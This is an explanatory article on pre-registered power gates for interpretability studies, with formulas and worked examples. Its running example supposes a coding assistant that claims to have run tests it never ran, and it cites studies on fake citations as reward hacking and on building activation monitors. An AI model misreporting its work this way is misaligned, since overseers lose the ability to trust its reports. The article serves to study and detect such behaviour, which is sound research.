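# Pre-registered feasibility gates in exploratory interpretability: stopping before the effect is computed when power is too low

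## What is a feasibility gate, and what does it stop?

A feasibility gate is a condition that researchers set before an analysis and must meet before computing the effect they are studying. If the condition fails, they stop without computing the effect. A power gate is a feasibility gate that requires enough statistical power to detect an effect of a given size.

Statisticians have long calculated sample sizes before experiments, and clinical researchers have long written down in advance what would make them abandon a trial. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside neural networks, have adopted the idea only recently and have no settled name for it. Most of the AI examples are 2026 preprints by single authors or small groups, and many of their gates test something other than statistical power.

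### Twelve transcripts against two hundred

In an invented example, a team has transcripts of a language model working as a coding assistant. In 12 transcripts the model claims to have run a test it never ran, and in 200 comparable ones it reports its work correctly. The team wants to know whether the model's internal states also differ between the two groups.

As the model processes text, each of its layers computes vectors of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations to predict some property, in this case which group a transcript belongs to. The team will measure separation, or how far the two groups differ inside the model, by the AUROC of the probe's scores. This is the probability that a randomly chosen transcript from the 12 scores higher than a randomly chosen one from the 200. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

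Researchers usually follow up a separation with further experiments. In activation patching, they copy activations from one run into another to find out which ones account for a difference in output. In steering, they add a vector to the activations while the model runs and watch whether its behaviour changes. They often build that vector from the difference between two groups' average activations, so if the separation was only noise, they end up steering with noise.

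Without a gate, the team trains a probe on one layer and gets an AUROC of 0.66. That could reflect a real difference or just which 12 transcripts the team happened to have, since moving one of them from the bottom of the ranking to the top shifts the AUROC by 0.08. After seeing this result, the team tries a middle layer, then tries averaging over the last few words. The third attempt gives 0.77, which the team reports in the paper as "suggestive". If every attempt had come out near 0.5, the team might have written that the model represents false and honest reports alike, which 12 transcripts could not support either.

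Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, measured how much such choices can change the result of a behavioural experiment. She ran 2,430 defensible versions of one test on language models, checking for anchoring (whether an earlier number pulls a later estimate towards it). The anchoring index ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive, so a researcher could have reported the human bias, its absence or its reverse. Her experiments concern what models write, not their activations, but trying another layer takes about as little effort as trying another prompt.

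With a gate, the same team first writes down that an AUROC below 0.70 would not be worth following up, and that it will train a probe only if the data could detect 0.70 with 80% power. It then calculates from the two group sizes that, even on favourable assumptions, the smallest AUROC the data could detect is about 0.74, so the gate fails. The team trains no probe, records the question as not evaluable, and either looks for more transcripts or turns to something else. It still does not know whether the groups separate, but it has no AUROC of 0.66 to explain.

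### Power, and the effect that would matter

Power is the probability that a test detects an effect of a stated size if that effect is real. A design with 80% power for some effect misses it one time in five. The minimum detectable effect (MDE) is the smallest true effect that a design detects with a stated power, usually 80%, at a stated false-positive rate, usually 5%.

Where no formula fits, simulation can give the minimum detectable effect (MDE). *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026) adds an effect of known size to artificial data, runs the exact test planned for the study, and repeats this 1,000 times for each of a range of effect sizes. The MDE is the size the test detects in 80% of runs. For some comparisons, no simulated size reached 80%, and the paper reports no MDE for those. It runs the simulation because a failure to find an effect is informative only to the extent that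 the design could have found one, which is also the basic argument for a power gate.

The MDE differs from a significance threshold, though the two are easy to confuse. *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* (2026) points out that an observed effect smaller than the MDE can still have a small p-value. In the transcript case, an observed AUROC of 0.69 would pass a conventional 5% test even though the MDE is 0.74. A significant result therefore doesn't show that the design was good enough, and a team that waits for the p-value before assessing the design lets the result influence its decision.

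The power gate compares the MDE with the smallest effect of interest, which is the smallest effect that would matter to the question. The team chooses this threshold on grounds other than the data in hand, and the gate passes when the MDE is no larger than the threshold. The team has to choose it before learning the MDE, because if they learn that the MDE is 0.74 and then decide that only separations above 0.75 are interesting, the gate cannot fail.

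*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026) tested whether a language model's scores for manuscripts track the outcome of peer review. It calculated the minimum detectable effect for one hypothesis before data collection, which is the right order. With 100 cases, this was a true AUROC of about 0.67, and the paper argued that a null result would therefore be informative. But it compared that figure with the range of values it considered plausible. That can be a laxer standard than the smallest effect that would matter, since researchers tend to expect effects larger than the smallest they would care about.

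### The three parts of a strict gate

In a strict gate, the team fixes the threshold in advance, checks whether it is met without seeing the effect, and does not compute the effect if the check fails. Some published gates have only one or two of these properties.

Researchers fix the threshold in advance by preregistering it, which means making a time-stamped record of their hypotheses, analyses and decision rules before they see the results. For a gate, the record must include the measure of separation, the error rate, the effect size and the rule for which transcripts count as cases, along with the required power, such as 80%. If the rule for cases isn't recorded, a team can turn 12 cases into 20 by loosening it.

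The gate is outcome-blind, meaning that the team checks it without access to the effect of interest or to anything that reveals it. The team can look at the counts 12 and 200 because they are the same whether or not the activations separate. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026), a preprint that searched eight models for a direction in activation space linked to capitulation, used "gate" differently, to mean a filter on results. A model passed if its AUROC was at least 0.70 and also exceeded a threshold computed from shuffled labels, and three of the eight did. A model that fails this filter may have no such direction, or the data may have been too limited to show one, and the result doesn't distinguish between the two.

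A late power check most easily undermines the last part, computing nothing after a failure. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), which studies whether post-training makes models invent references, registered a gate of 80% power and reported 97.5% and 95.5% for two of its tests, based on a roster of 23 models. Fewer models ran, and the shortfall was noticed only after one of those tests had returned a null. With the smaller roster, that test had only about 73% power to detect the registered effect. The preprint discloses this sequence and calls the null uninformative. The threshold was sound and came from the registration, but nobody applied it until the test's result was already known.

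When a gate stops an analysis before the effect is computed, the outcome is "not evaluable" rather than null, because a null result requires an estimate that detected nothing, and the team made no estimate. *Behaviour Is an Incomplete Measure of Reasoning Development* (2026) uses this label for an analysis whose held-out data, frozen beforehand, could not support the planned statistic. The decision procedure gave a positive verdict on a positive control, a case in which the effect is known to be present, so the procedure worked and the problem was that the data did not suit the statistic. Suitable data is a broader requirement than adequate power.

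### A gate without a hypothesis

The transcript study is exploratory, meaning that it looks for patterns and may suggest a hypothesis. A confirmatory analysis tests a hypothesis that researchers fixed in advance, and preregistration exists largely to keep the two kinds of analysis separate. *Preregistering NLP research* (van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer, 2021) states that exploratory work does not require preregistration, because its goal is to get a sense of what is possible. Preregistering a gate for an exploratory analysis can therefore seem like using a confirmatory tool where it doesn't belong.

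A feasibility gate makes no claim about the model, so a team can write one without a hypothesis about whether or why the groups separate. For example, "Twelve cases cannot detect an AUROC of 0.70" is true or false regardless of what happens in the activations. The team needs only a measure, an error rate and an idea of what would be worth finding. Similar rules already exist in research that has no hypothesis to test. Van Miltenburg and colleagues reproduce a preregistration form for qualitative research, which aims to develop theories rather than test them, and the form asks researchers to state what will make them stop collecting data. In interpretability, *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) reserves the label "exploratory" for analyses whose decision rule was fixed in its code before the data arrived, but without a frozen preregistration.

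The gate somewhat limits what a researcher can explore. An exploratory researcher would like to try thirty layers and several ways of averaging, but a power figure for one measure at one layer does not cover that whole search. The team can either narrow the search before the gate or calculate the gate for the whole search, and the second option is harder to pass. An analysis that passes is still exploratory. Any separation it finds is a pattern in one dataset and needs to be tested on fresh transcripts.

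### Progression criteria in pilot trials

Medicine has a practice similar to a feasibility gate. Before a large randomised trial, researchers often run a small pilot to learn whether the large one is feasible, and they set progression criteria for deciding whether to go ahead. Mellor, Albury and colleagues (2023), in *Recommendations for progression criteria during external randomised pilot trial design*, recommend setting these criteria before the pilot begins, so that its findings cannot influence them. The common format is a traffic light, with green for go, amber for amend and red for stop.

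Smith, Khoury and colleagues (2023), in *Hospital-based caregiver intervention for people following hip fracture surgery (HIP HELPER)*, piloted a training programme for relatives who look after patients with a broken hip. One criterion was the share of eligible patients who agreed to randomisation. Above 40% was green, 20% to 40% was amber, and below 20% was red. The pilot reached 11%. A second criterion, the share of participants who received the programme as planned, was also red, at 48% against a limit of 50%. The team nevertheless concluded that the design needed modification, citing pandemic visiting rules that had kept staff from approaching patient and relative together.

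This did not breach the field's standards. Mellor and colleagues advise treating the criteria as "guidelines rather than strict rules", and red as a sign of major problems that may or may not have a remedy. Teams can also change the thresholds. *Informing efficient randomised controlled trials* (Avery, Williamson and colleagues, 2017) describes an obesity surgery trial whose team initially expected 30% of eligible patients to consent. Fewer did, so the team lowered the assumption to 20% and the trial went ahead.

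Progression criteria, like strict gates, are mostly applied without looking at the effect. The reporting guideline for pilot trials, *CONSORT 2010 statement* (Eldridge, Chan and colleagues, 2016), recommends against testing in a pilot whether the treatment works, because a pilot is usually too small to tell. But progression criteria leave more room for judgement afterwards than strict gates do. That leniency makes sense for recruitment, where staff can change how they approach people and a later trial will collect new data anyway. It makes less sense for an archive of 12 transcripts that somebody is about to analyse, because the only way to amend that study is to find more transcripts. Of the trials that Avery and colleagues list, TasP, a trial of early HIV treatment, comes closest to having a power gate. Its criterion for continuing was evidence that the full trial would reach adequate power,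 judged from factors such as how common HIV was and how many people took up testing.

### Futility stopping in sequential trials

Other trials stop because of the effect observed so far. In a group sequential design, researchers plan a fixed number of looks at the accumulating results and set a boundary for each. Boundaries for early success must be stricter than the usual p < 0.05 because every extra look adds another chance of a false positive. For example, with five evenly spaced looks, Pocock's scheme requires roughly p < 0.016 at each. Researchers can also set a futility boundary, which ends the trial when a significant result has become unlikely.

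*Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* (Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner, 2023) uses the example of the SHINE trial, which compared intensive with standard blood sugar control after a stroke. The trial planned to enrol 1,400 patients, with interim looks after about 500, 700, 900 and 1,100 had completed follow-up. The investigators would consider stopping for futility if the p-value was at least 0.949 at the first look, 0.896 at the second, 0.652 at the third or 0.293 at the fourth. Early on, the groups' outcomes had to be almost identical to meet the threshold. The rule was non-binding, so the investigators could continue even if it was met. The trial stopped after the fourth look, with 1,151 patients enrolled, and reported favourable outcomes in 20.5% of the intensive group and 21.6% of the standard group.

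Many futility rules use conditional power, the probability that the trial will end with a significant result given the data so far. Walter, Han and colleagues (2020), in *A systematic survey of randomised trials that stopped early*, give the one-sided formula for the k-th look:

$$CP_k(\theta) = 1-\Phi\left(\frac{c_\alpha - Z_k\sqrt{t_k} - \theta\sqrt{I_K}\,(1-t_k)}{\sqrt{1-t_k}}\right)$$

Here θ is the true effect the researchers assume, Z_k the test statistic observed so far, t_k the fraction of the planned information already collected, I_K the information the complete trial would provide (one over the squared standard error), c_α the critical value of the test and Φ the normal distribution function. Typical stopping thresholds lie between 0.10 and 0.15, assuming the original θ is correct. At the start t_k is zero, so the term with Z_k vanishes and the formula reduces to 1 − Φ(c_α − θ√I_K),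 the ordinary power of the design. A power gate uses this starting value, which doesn't depend on any observed effect.

A futility decision does use Z_k, so it biases the estimate. Walter and colleagues showed in earlier work that trials that stop for futility tend to underestimate the treatment effect, possibly by a lot, while trials that have a futility rule but continue overestimate it somewhat. Of the 52 futility-stopped trials in their survey, 58% had not specified any stopping criterion in advance.

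A futility stop also relies on a forecast about the effect, which can be wrong. In March 2019, Biogen ended two large trials of the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab because an interim analysis predicted that the drug would be ineffective. Six months later, as *Lessons Learned from Approval of Aducanumab for Alzheimer’s Disease* recounts, Biogen announced that the prediction had been wrong and that the high-dose group in one of the trials had met its main endpoint. A failed power gate involves no such prediction, so the team with 12 transcripts can stop without judging whether the groups separate.

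Sequential designs have spread beyond medicine. André and Reinholtz (2024), in *Pre-Registered Interim Analysis Designs (PRIADs)*, reanalysed 212 consumer-research studies and estimated that preregistered interim looks would have cut participant costs by 20 to 29%. These savings come from not collecting later data, so they don't apply to a fixed archive. A team still gathering transcripts could use a gate before the first look and a futility boundary after it.

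### Power calculated after the result

Some papers calculate power after the effect is known. *Capable but Careless* (2026), a study of whether computer-using AI agents leak private information, does this alongside a proper minimum detectable effect (MDE) calculation. One table gives the smallest difference in leakage rates that each part of the study could detect. For the main part, with 117 cases, this is 11.7 percentage points at 80% power. Another table gives "retrospective power" above 0.997 for each of four comparisons the study had already observed. This second table adds little, because power computed from the observed effect mostly restates the p-value.

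A late power calculation is more useful when the effect size comes from a source other than the observed result. The citation preprint's recalculation used the effect size declared in its registration, so readers could judge how much evidence the null result provided. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* added an MDE for one of its comparisons after unblinding and labeled it post hoc. Because of that MDE, the paper did not treat a small gap between two methods as evidence that they were equivalent.

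## How is the gate calculated for a measurement inside a model?

To calculate a power gate, a team needs the standard error of its measurement: the typical distance between an estimate and the true value when researchers repeat a study on new samples. The minimum detectable effect (MDE) is a multiple of it:

$$\text{MDE} = \left(z_{1-\alpha/2} + z_{1-\beta}\right)\times \text{SE}$$

Here α is the false-positive rate, 1 − β is the power, and z_q is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability q. At a two-sided 5% level, the z for the error rate is 1.96, so an estimate is significant if it lies at least 1.96 standard errors from no effect. If the true effect were exactly that size, only half of the estimates would be significant, because estimates scatter evenly around the true effect. Adding 0.84, the z for 80% power, gives the effect size at which 80% of estimates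 would be significant. The multiplier is therefore 2.80, or 3.24 for 90% power. It is the same for every measurement, so the main difficulty is finding the right standard error.

### Means, pairs and AUROCs

For a difference in means, the team projects each transcript's activations onto a direction it fixed in advance, which gives one number per transcript, and compares the averages of the two groups. If these numbers have standard deviation σ within each group, then

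$$\text{SE} = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_0}}$$

With 12 and 200 transcripts this is 0.30σ, so the MDE is 0.83σ.

Proportions, such as the share of patched runs in which a model changes its answer, work the same way. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026), a study of whether emotional narratives sway models' approval decisions, gives the MDE for two proportions as 2.80 × √(2p(1 − p)/n), where p is the average rate and n is the number of runs per condition. With 20 runs per condition and an approval rate of 35%, the formula gives 0.42 (the paper has 0.44), so the study could reliably detect only a change of more than 40 percentage points. For its pooled data of 14,618 decisions, the paper gives 2.2 points in one place and 1.6 in another. The result depends on what n counts, since the formula gives 2.2 if the two conditions share the 14,618 decisions and 1.6 if each condition has that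 many.

In a paired design, the team measures each prompt twice, for example with and without a patch, and analyses the differences. The standard error is then σ_d/√n, where σ_d = σ√(2(1 − ρ)) and ρ is the correlation between the two measurements. Suppose the team could write, for each of its 12 false claims, a matching transcript in which the model really did run the test. At a correlation of 0.8, the MDE would be 0.51σ, or 0.56σ after allowing for the uncertainty of a standard deviation estimated from 12 pairs. The 12 pairs could then detect a smaller effect than a comparison of 12 transcripts with 200, but this advantage disappears at a correlation of 0.5.

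When the paired outcome is a yes or a no, only the pairs that disagree carry information, and the standard error is about √(q/n), where q is the share of the n pairs that disagree. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) looked for biases that models do not mention, using 766 to 2,500 pairs of inputs in the final stage of each experiment. If 10% of pairs disagree, the MDE at an uncorrected 5% level is 3.2 percentage points with 766 pairs and 1.8 with 2,500. The paper detected its smallest biases, 1.5 to 2.2 points, with its larger samples or its less strict corrections for multiple tests.

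For an AUROC, the usual starting point is the standard error at chance:

$$\text{SE}_0 = \sqrt{\frac{n_1+n_0+1}{12\,n_1 n_0}}$$

This assumes the labels are unrelated to the scores, so every ordering of the transcripts is equally likely. Because the AUROC depends only on ranks, the formula contains no σ, and the team can calculate it from two counts without looking at the activations.

### Twelve against two hundred, step by step

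The calculation for the team with 12 false claims and 200 honest reports goes as follows:

1. n₁ + n₀ + 1 is 213, and 12 × 12 × 200 is 28,800.
2. 213/28,800 is 0.0074, and its square root, the standard error, is 0.086.
3. 2.80 × 0.086 is 0.24.
4. Added to 0.5, this gives a smallest detectable AUROC of about 0.74.

This is above the team's threshold of 0.70, so the gate fails. Solving the same formula for n₁ shows that the gate would pass with 18 false claims.

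Adding honest transcripts would hardly help. As n₀ grows, the standard error approaches 1/√(12n₁), which is 0.083 for 12 false claims, and the smallest detectable AUROC falls only to 0.73. With fewer than 17 false claims, the measurement would fail this gate however many honest transcripts were added. The size of the rarer class sets the limit, and in safety research that class is usually the behaviour people want to study.

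All these figures use the variance at chance, but the variance changes when the groups differ. A more exact calculation uses the variance at chance for the significance threshold and the variance at the true AUROC for the power term. If the scores in both groups are normal with equal spread, this lowers the MDE from 0.74 to 0.73. If instead half of the false claims leave a very clear trace in the activations and the other half leave none, the MDE rises to 0.75, because the result depends heavily on how many of the 12 leave a trace.

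The team can check this with a simulation that draws 200 scores from a standard normal distribution and 12 from the same distribution with its mean shifted by √2 Φ⁻¹(A), which makes the true AUROC equal to A. They run it several thousand times for each of a range of values of A and find the value at which the planned test detects the effect in 80% of runs. With these distributions, that value should be near 0.73, so a result of 0.80 would suggest a mistake in the code.

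### Searching over layers, positions and features

The figure of 0.74 applies to one measure at one layer. A team that trains a probe at each of 32 layers and reports the best one has 32 chances of a false positive. The Bonferroni correction divides the error rate by the number of tests, so each layer is tested at 0.05/32, or about 0.0016. This raises the z for the error rate from 1.96 to 3.16, the multiplier from 2.80 to 4.00, and the smallest detectable AUROC from 0.74 to 0.84. To detect 0.70, the team would need about 41 false claims.

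Bonferroni is stricter than necessary when the tests are correlated. Tests on neighbouring layers are strongly correlated because each layer adds its output to what earlier layers computed. A permutation test accounts for this. The team shuffles the labels, records the highest AUROC across all 32 layers, repeats this many times, and sets the threshold at the value that only 5% of the shuffles exceed. If all 32 layers were copies of one another, this threshold would equal the one for a single layer. The MDE for the whole search therefore lies between 0.74 and 0.84. Even the lower end is above 0.70, so in this case the gate fails whichever correction is right.

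Searches with more tests need larger effects. Testing five token positions at each layer makes 160 tests and raises the Bonferroni figure to 0.88. A sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into many features of which only a few are active at a time, might offer 16,384 features to test, which would raise the figure to 0.97. These figures are rough because the normal approximation is inaccurate near 1, but 12 examples clearly cannot support that kind of search.

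### Examples that share a template

The formulas assume that each example is an independent draw. Interpretability datasets often break this assumption, because researchers generate many prompts from a few templates or collect several transcripts of the same task. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

$$\text{Design effect} = 1 + (m-1)\times\text{ICC}$$

Here m is the number of examples per template and ICC is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variance that lies between templates. The effective sample size is the number of examples divided by the design effect. Suppose the 12 false claims come from four coding tasks, three from each, and the honest reports come from other tasks, also three from each. With an intraclass correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 2. The 12 false claims then count as 6 and the 200 honest reports as 100, which raises the smallest detectable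 AUROC at one layer to 0.84.

Teams seldom know the intraclass correlation in advance, but ordinary benchmarks show how large it can get. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) compared standard errors with and without a correction for clustering. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the corrected standard error was 3.05 times the naive one. That implies a design effect of 9.3, equivalent to having about 1,030 independent questions, and an intraclass correlation of roughly 0.54 if every passage has the same number of questions. For MGSM, which has 250 maths problems, each in ten languages, the ratio was 1.88, which implies a correlation of about 0.28. For RACE-H, the ratio was only 1.10. These figures are for right and wrong answers. The correlation may well be higher for activations, which also reflect the wording that prompts from the same template share.

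Clustering does less harm when every task has both false and honest reports, because differences between tasks then largely cancel, as they do in a paired design. The worst case is a template that appears only in false reports or only in honest ones. A probe can then score well by detecting the template, and no correction to the standard error will fix that.

A team can resample whole clusters instead of using a formula. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples questions together with all their paraphrases. It also cites Messing's finding that the standard errors in typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small. The true standard errors would then be 1.7 to 2.5 times the reported ones, and a gate that used the reported ones would understate the MDE by the same factor.

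### Weak labels and trained probes

A correct label may apply to only part of the data. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, describe an auditor who trains a probe to detect gender. The probe's AUROC is 1.0 on pairs such as "He is a doctor" and "She is a doctor", where every sentence contains a gender marker. With the same probe and model, the AUROC is 0.70 on a realistic set of texts in which seven out of ten sentences don't mention gender. It is 0.55 on 100 sentences with even fewer markers, which the auditor can't distinguish from chance.

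Their theory gives the smallest share of marked examples, f*, at which a test on n held-out examples in two equal classes can detect anything:

$$f^{*} \approx \frac{2.05\,(z_{1-\alpha}+z_{1-\beta})}{s\sqrt{n}}$$

Here s is the distance between the two marked groups in standard deviations. The formula combines the standard error at chance, about 0.58/√n for equal classes, with the rise in AUROC, roughly 0.28 × s × f when s and f are small. With s = 1, 100 examples and a one-sided 5% test, f* is about 0.5, so half of the examples would have to carry the marker. Below the limit, Hai and Li recommend reporting a null result as "underpowered" and not as "unbiased". In the transcript study, an honest mix-up labelled as a false claim would dilute the signal in a similar way.

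Training the probe reduces power further. The calculation for 12 against 200 assumes a direction fixed before the team scores any transcript. If the team has to learn the direction from the same transcripts, it can't use the AUROC on the training data, because activations often have thousands of dimensions, and a linear probe can almost always separate 212 points perfectly in that many dimensions, even with random labels. The team could train on half of the transcripts and test on the rest, which leaves 6 against 100 and an MDE of 0.84. Cross-validation, in which each transcript takes a turn in the test set, allows the team to score all 12, but the training sets overlap, so the chance formula holds only approximately. Hai and Li therefore ran their whole cross-validated procedure on data without any signal to measure its real false-positive rate.

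The learned direction is also noisy. Suppose the activations vary independently in D = 100 directions, with equal spread in each, and the best possible direction separates the groups by s standard deviations. A probe that simply takes the difference between the two groups' average activations will, on new transcripts, separate them by about

$$s_{\text{probe}} \approx \frac{s^2}{\sqrt{s^2 + D\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_0}\right)}}$$

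If the best direction has an AUROC of 0.74, the probe trained on 12 and 200 transcripts will reach only about 0.57. For the probe to reach 0.74, the best direction would need an AUROC of about 0.90. More sophisticated probes can do better when the activations have structure they can exploit, but Hai and Li prove that no method can guarantee excess error that shrinks faster than √(D/n), where D is the number of dimensions in which the relevant activations vary.

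The following figures all assume 200 honest reports, 80% power and a two-sided 5% level:

| Analysis | Smallest detectable AUROC with 12 false claims | False claims needed to detect 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| One layer, fixed direction | 0.74 | 18 |
| 32 layers, Bonferroni | 0.84 | 41 |
| 32 layers × 5 positions, Bonferroni | 0.88 | 53 |
| 16,384 features, Bonferroni | 0.97 | about 93 |
| One layer, design effect of 2 | 0.84 | 40 |
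| One layer, half of each group for training | 0.84 | 40 |
| 32 layers and a design effect of 2 | 0.99 | 101 |

### Prompts, training runs or models

The right standard error also depends on what the team wants to generalise to. Miller treats the questions in an evaluation as a sample from a much larger imagined population of questions. Similarly, a claim that one model's activations differ when it reports falsely is about new transcripts from that model, so the transcripts are the sample. If the team claims that language models in general show this difference, it is generalising to new models. The models are then the sample, and 10,000 prompts run on eight models amount to eight observations.

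Suppose a team measures AUROC in eight models, with a standard error of 0.03 in each, and the true AUROC varies between models with a standard deviation of 0.08. The smallest average AUROC the team can detect is about 0.60. Unlimited prompts for every model would lower this only to 0.59. Lowering it much further would require more models, and several sizes of one model family help less than the same number of unrelated models.

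Claims about a training method need repeated training runs. *A Controlled, Internally Audited Negative Result* (2026), a study of a deepfake detector, reports an MDE of 0.9 AUROC points (one point is 0.01) when it pools all the videos. The MDE is 1.5 points when each training run is the unit, with three runs per method, and 1.7 points under an estimator that accounts for both videos and runs. The two larger figures are the relevant ones for judging the method.

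Treating repeated answers to the same prompt as independent samples also inflates the count. Miller splits the variance of an average score into two parts, one from the choice of questions and one from randomness in the answers. Sampling K answers per question divides only the second part by K. In his example, where answers are either right or wrong and question difficulty is spread evenly, four answers per question halve the total variance, and no number of answers can remove more than two thirds of it. A team that reruns its four coding tasks a hundred times will measure performance on those tasks precisely but learn little about performance on other tasks.

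### How much do circuits vary?

Interpretability researchers also search for circuits, small sets of connections inside a network that account for a behaviour. To score a connection, they replace its signal with the one from a corrupted prompt and measure how much the output changes. They average the scores over many prompts and keep the connections that score highest. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) treated the resulting circuit as an estimate and measured how much it varies.

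In gpt2-small, a small and much-studied model, exact edge scores varied widely between prompts of the same kind, with a standard deviation often close to half the mean. Exact scores are slow to compute, so most researchers use a faster gradient-based approximation, for which the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. A gate that requires 80% power to detect a 10% difference in one edge's average score between two sets of prompts would require about 390 prompts per set if the standard deviation is half the mean, and about 1,570 if it equals the mean.

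Méloux and colleagues reran circuit discovery on 100 resampled versions of each dataset, covering three simple language tasks and models of up to about a billion parameters. They compared circuits by the Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The average was 0.56, though it was only 0.33 to 0.42 for the larger models on two of the tasks. With newly generated datasets, the average was 0.79. They suggest that the general mechanism is more robust than the individual edges, but this doesn't fully explain the gap between the two averages, because new datasets carry sampling noise too.

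In one model, changing how the method averages scores and what it substitutes for the original signal also produced a circuit whose overlap with the median circuit was only 0.09. The paper tentatively proposes calling a circuit stable only if its average Jaccard index under resampling is above 0.8. One of the eight combinations of model and task in its own resampling results meets that standard.

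A comparison between circuits therefore needs repeated extractions. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits from five models to see whether a model copies rare and common words by different mechanisms. They tested whether a circuit performs better on the word frequencies it was extracted from. With 15 paired differences per model, they estimated that the test had 80% power to detect an accuracy advantage of 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. They warn that this power is nominal, because the 15 differences come from only three draws of the data and share circuits. If the five differences within each draw were perfectly correlated, the effective sample would be 3, and the detectable advantage would be at least 2.2 times as large, or about 3 to 6 points.

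### Choosing the smallest effect of interest

Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, advises engineers to set the smallest effect of interest at the smallest change that would alter their decision. For a measurement inside a model, this decision is usually what to do next with the separation.

A team that hopes to build a monitor can translate the AUROC into error rates. If scores are normally distributed with equal spread in both groups, and the monitor flags 5% of honest reports, it would catch 18% of false reports at an AUROC of 0.70, 32% at 0.80, and 57% at 0.90. A team that needs to catch half of the false reports could therefore set the gate's threshold close to 0.90, which 12 transcripts can detect at a single layer. A team that only wants to know which layer to patch next might accept 0.70, since a weak separation can still point to the right layer, but the same 12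 transcripts can be too few to detect it.

If transcript length alone separates false from honest reports with an AUROC of 0.65, a probe that reaches 0.70 adds little. The effect of interest is then the probe's improvement over 0.65 rather than over chance, so the team has to calculate the MDE for a difference between two correlated AUROCs.

Published effects make poor thresholds. Jarmak notes that when an underpowered study reaches significance, its estimate tends to be too large, because only large estimates are significant at low power. A team that uses an AUROC of 0.85 from such a study as its threshold will pass the gate easily and may then miss a real separation of 0.70.

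Pilot data have a similar problem. Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, studied how much a score for faithful reasoning rises when evaluators count only correctly answered problems. They ran a pilot of 100 cases per model and used the observed gaps to project how many cases they would need for 80% power. For one model, the pilot gap was 3.8 percentage points, and they projected that they would need about 1,800 cases. They ran 300 anyway and found a gap of 6.0 points (p = 0.046). A gate that used the pilot's gap would have stopped that run. The 6.0-point estimate may be too high, since its 95% interval runs from 0.2 to 11.8.

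A pilot is better for estimating variance. Jarmak cites a recommendation of at least 20 pilot runs for this and adds that the final design should leave a margin, because a small pilot can understate the variance.

### Simulation with planted effects

For many interpretability measurements, no formula gives the MDE. Neither the Jaccard index between two circuits nor the best cross-validated AUROC over 32 overlapping layers has a simple standard error. Formulas are also misleading when outcomes cluster at complete success and complete failure, and with very small samples they can fail to show that a test cannot reach significance. In these cases, the team has to simulate its own analysis on data with planted effects.

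For the transcript study, a simulation could work like this:

1. Take activations from honest transcripts that play no part in the study, for the same model and layers.
2. Choose 12 at random to act as false claims and 200 as honest reports, keeping the grouping by task that the real data have.
3. Add a vector of known length to the activations of the 12, in a randomly chosen direction.
4. Run the complete planned analysis, including probe training, cross-validation and the search over layers, and record whether the result is significant.
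5. Repeat this about 1,000 times for each of several vector lengths, and find the length that the analysis detects 80% of the time.
6. Convert that length into the AUROC that somebody who knew the direction would get, and compare it with the smallest AUROC of interest.

One of the lengths should be zero. At that length, the analysis should report an effect in about 5% of runs. A much higher rate would mean that the test is faulty. With 1,000 repeats, an estimated power of 80% is accurate to within about 2.5 percentage points.

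The minimum detectable effect (MDE) depends on the kind of effect the team plants. A constant shift in one direction is easy for a linear probe to detect, but a real difference might appear in only half of the false claims, or at a different position in each transcript. Planting two or three kinds of effect shows how much the MDE varies, and a cautious team uses the largest one.

*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* used a version of this approach for its manuscript scores. It simulated papers with a hidden quality that drives both the editorial decision and, with more noise, the model's score, and varied the strength of the link. Its MDE of 0.67 for 100 cases is close to the 0.66 that the chance formula gives for two equal groups. A simulation is worth running when the design is more complicated than two equal groups.

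Bayat Makou and colleagues planted an effect in the model itself. They trained small transformers on a task in which one cue means the model should copy a word from the prompt and another means it should answer from memory. They disabled components directly to confirm that the two rules relied on different parts of the network in six trained models. Their circuit analysis found the difference in those models. This positive control shows that the method can detect separate mechanisms when they exist. But the planted difference was large, so the test doesn't show how small a difference the method can detect. To measure that, they would need to train models whose two mechanisms overlap to varying degrees and find where the detection rate falls below 80%.

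## What may be looked at before the gate is decided?

To calculate the minimum detectable effect (MDE), a team needs the group sizes and, for many measures, a standard deviation or real activations. If the team learns the effect while collecting them, the gate is no longer outcome-blind.

### The order of work

For the study of 12 false claims and 200 honest reports, a safe order is:

1. Preregister the terms of the gate, including the layer. Write the analysis code too, and test it on artificial or unrelated data.
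2. Apply the preregistered rule for cases, remove unusable transcripts, and count what remains in each group and how many coding tasks it comes from.
3. Estimate the noise: the spread within a group and the correlation between transcripts of the same task.
4. Compute the MDE.
5. Record whether the gate passed, with the date.
6. If it passed, join the labels to the activations and run the planned comparison. If it failed, stop.

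The team has to settle exclusions before it sees any scores because excluding a few transcripts can change the result. The AUROC is the share of honest reports that each false claim outranks, averaged over the 12 false claims. Suppose it is 0.66, and two of the 12 each outrank only 10% of the honest reports. If the team sees this and then excludes those two transcripts as "unusable", the AUROC rises to 0.77.

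The team has to read and label the transcripts and check that the activations saved correctly. Neither task reveals the effect, which is a relationship between labels and activations. The team can therefore look at much of its data before the gate is decided, as long as it keeps the labels and activations separate.

| Quantity | Before the verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Number of transcripts and tasks in each group | Safe | The counts are the same whether or not the groups separate |
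| Missing or corrupted activations | Safe | The team needs the final counts, and a missing file has no score |
| Standard deviation within a group | Safe if the code prints nothing else | Shifting a whole group leaves its spread unchanged |
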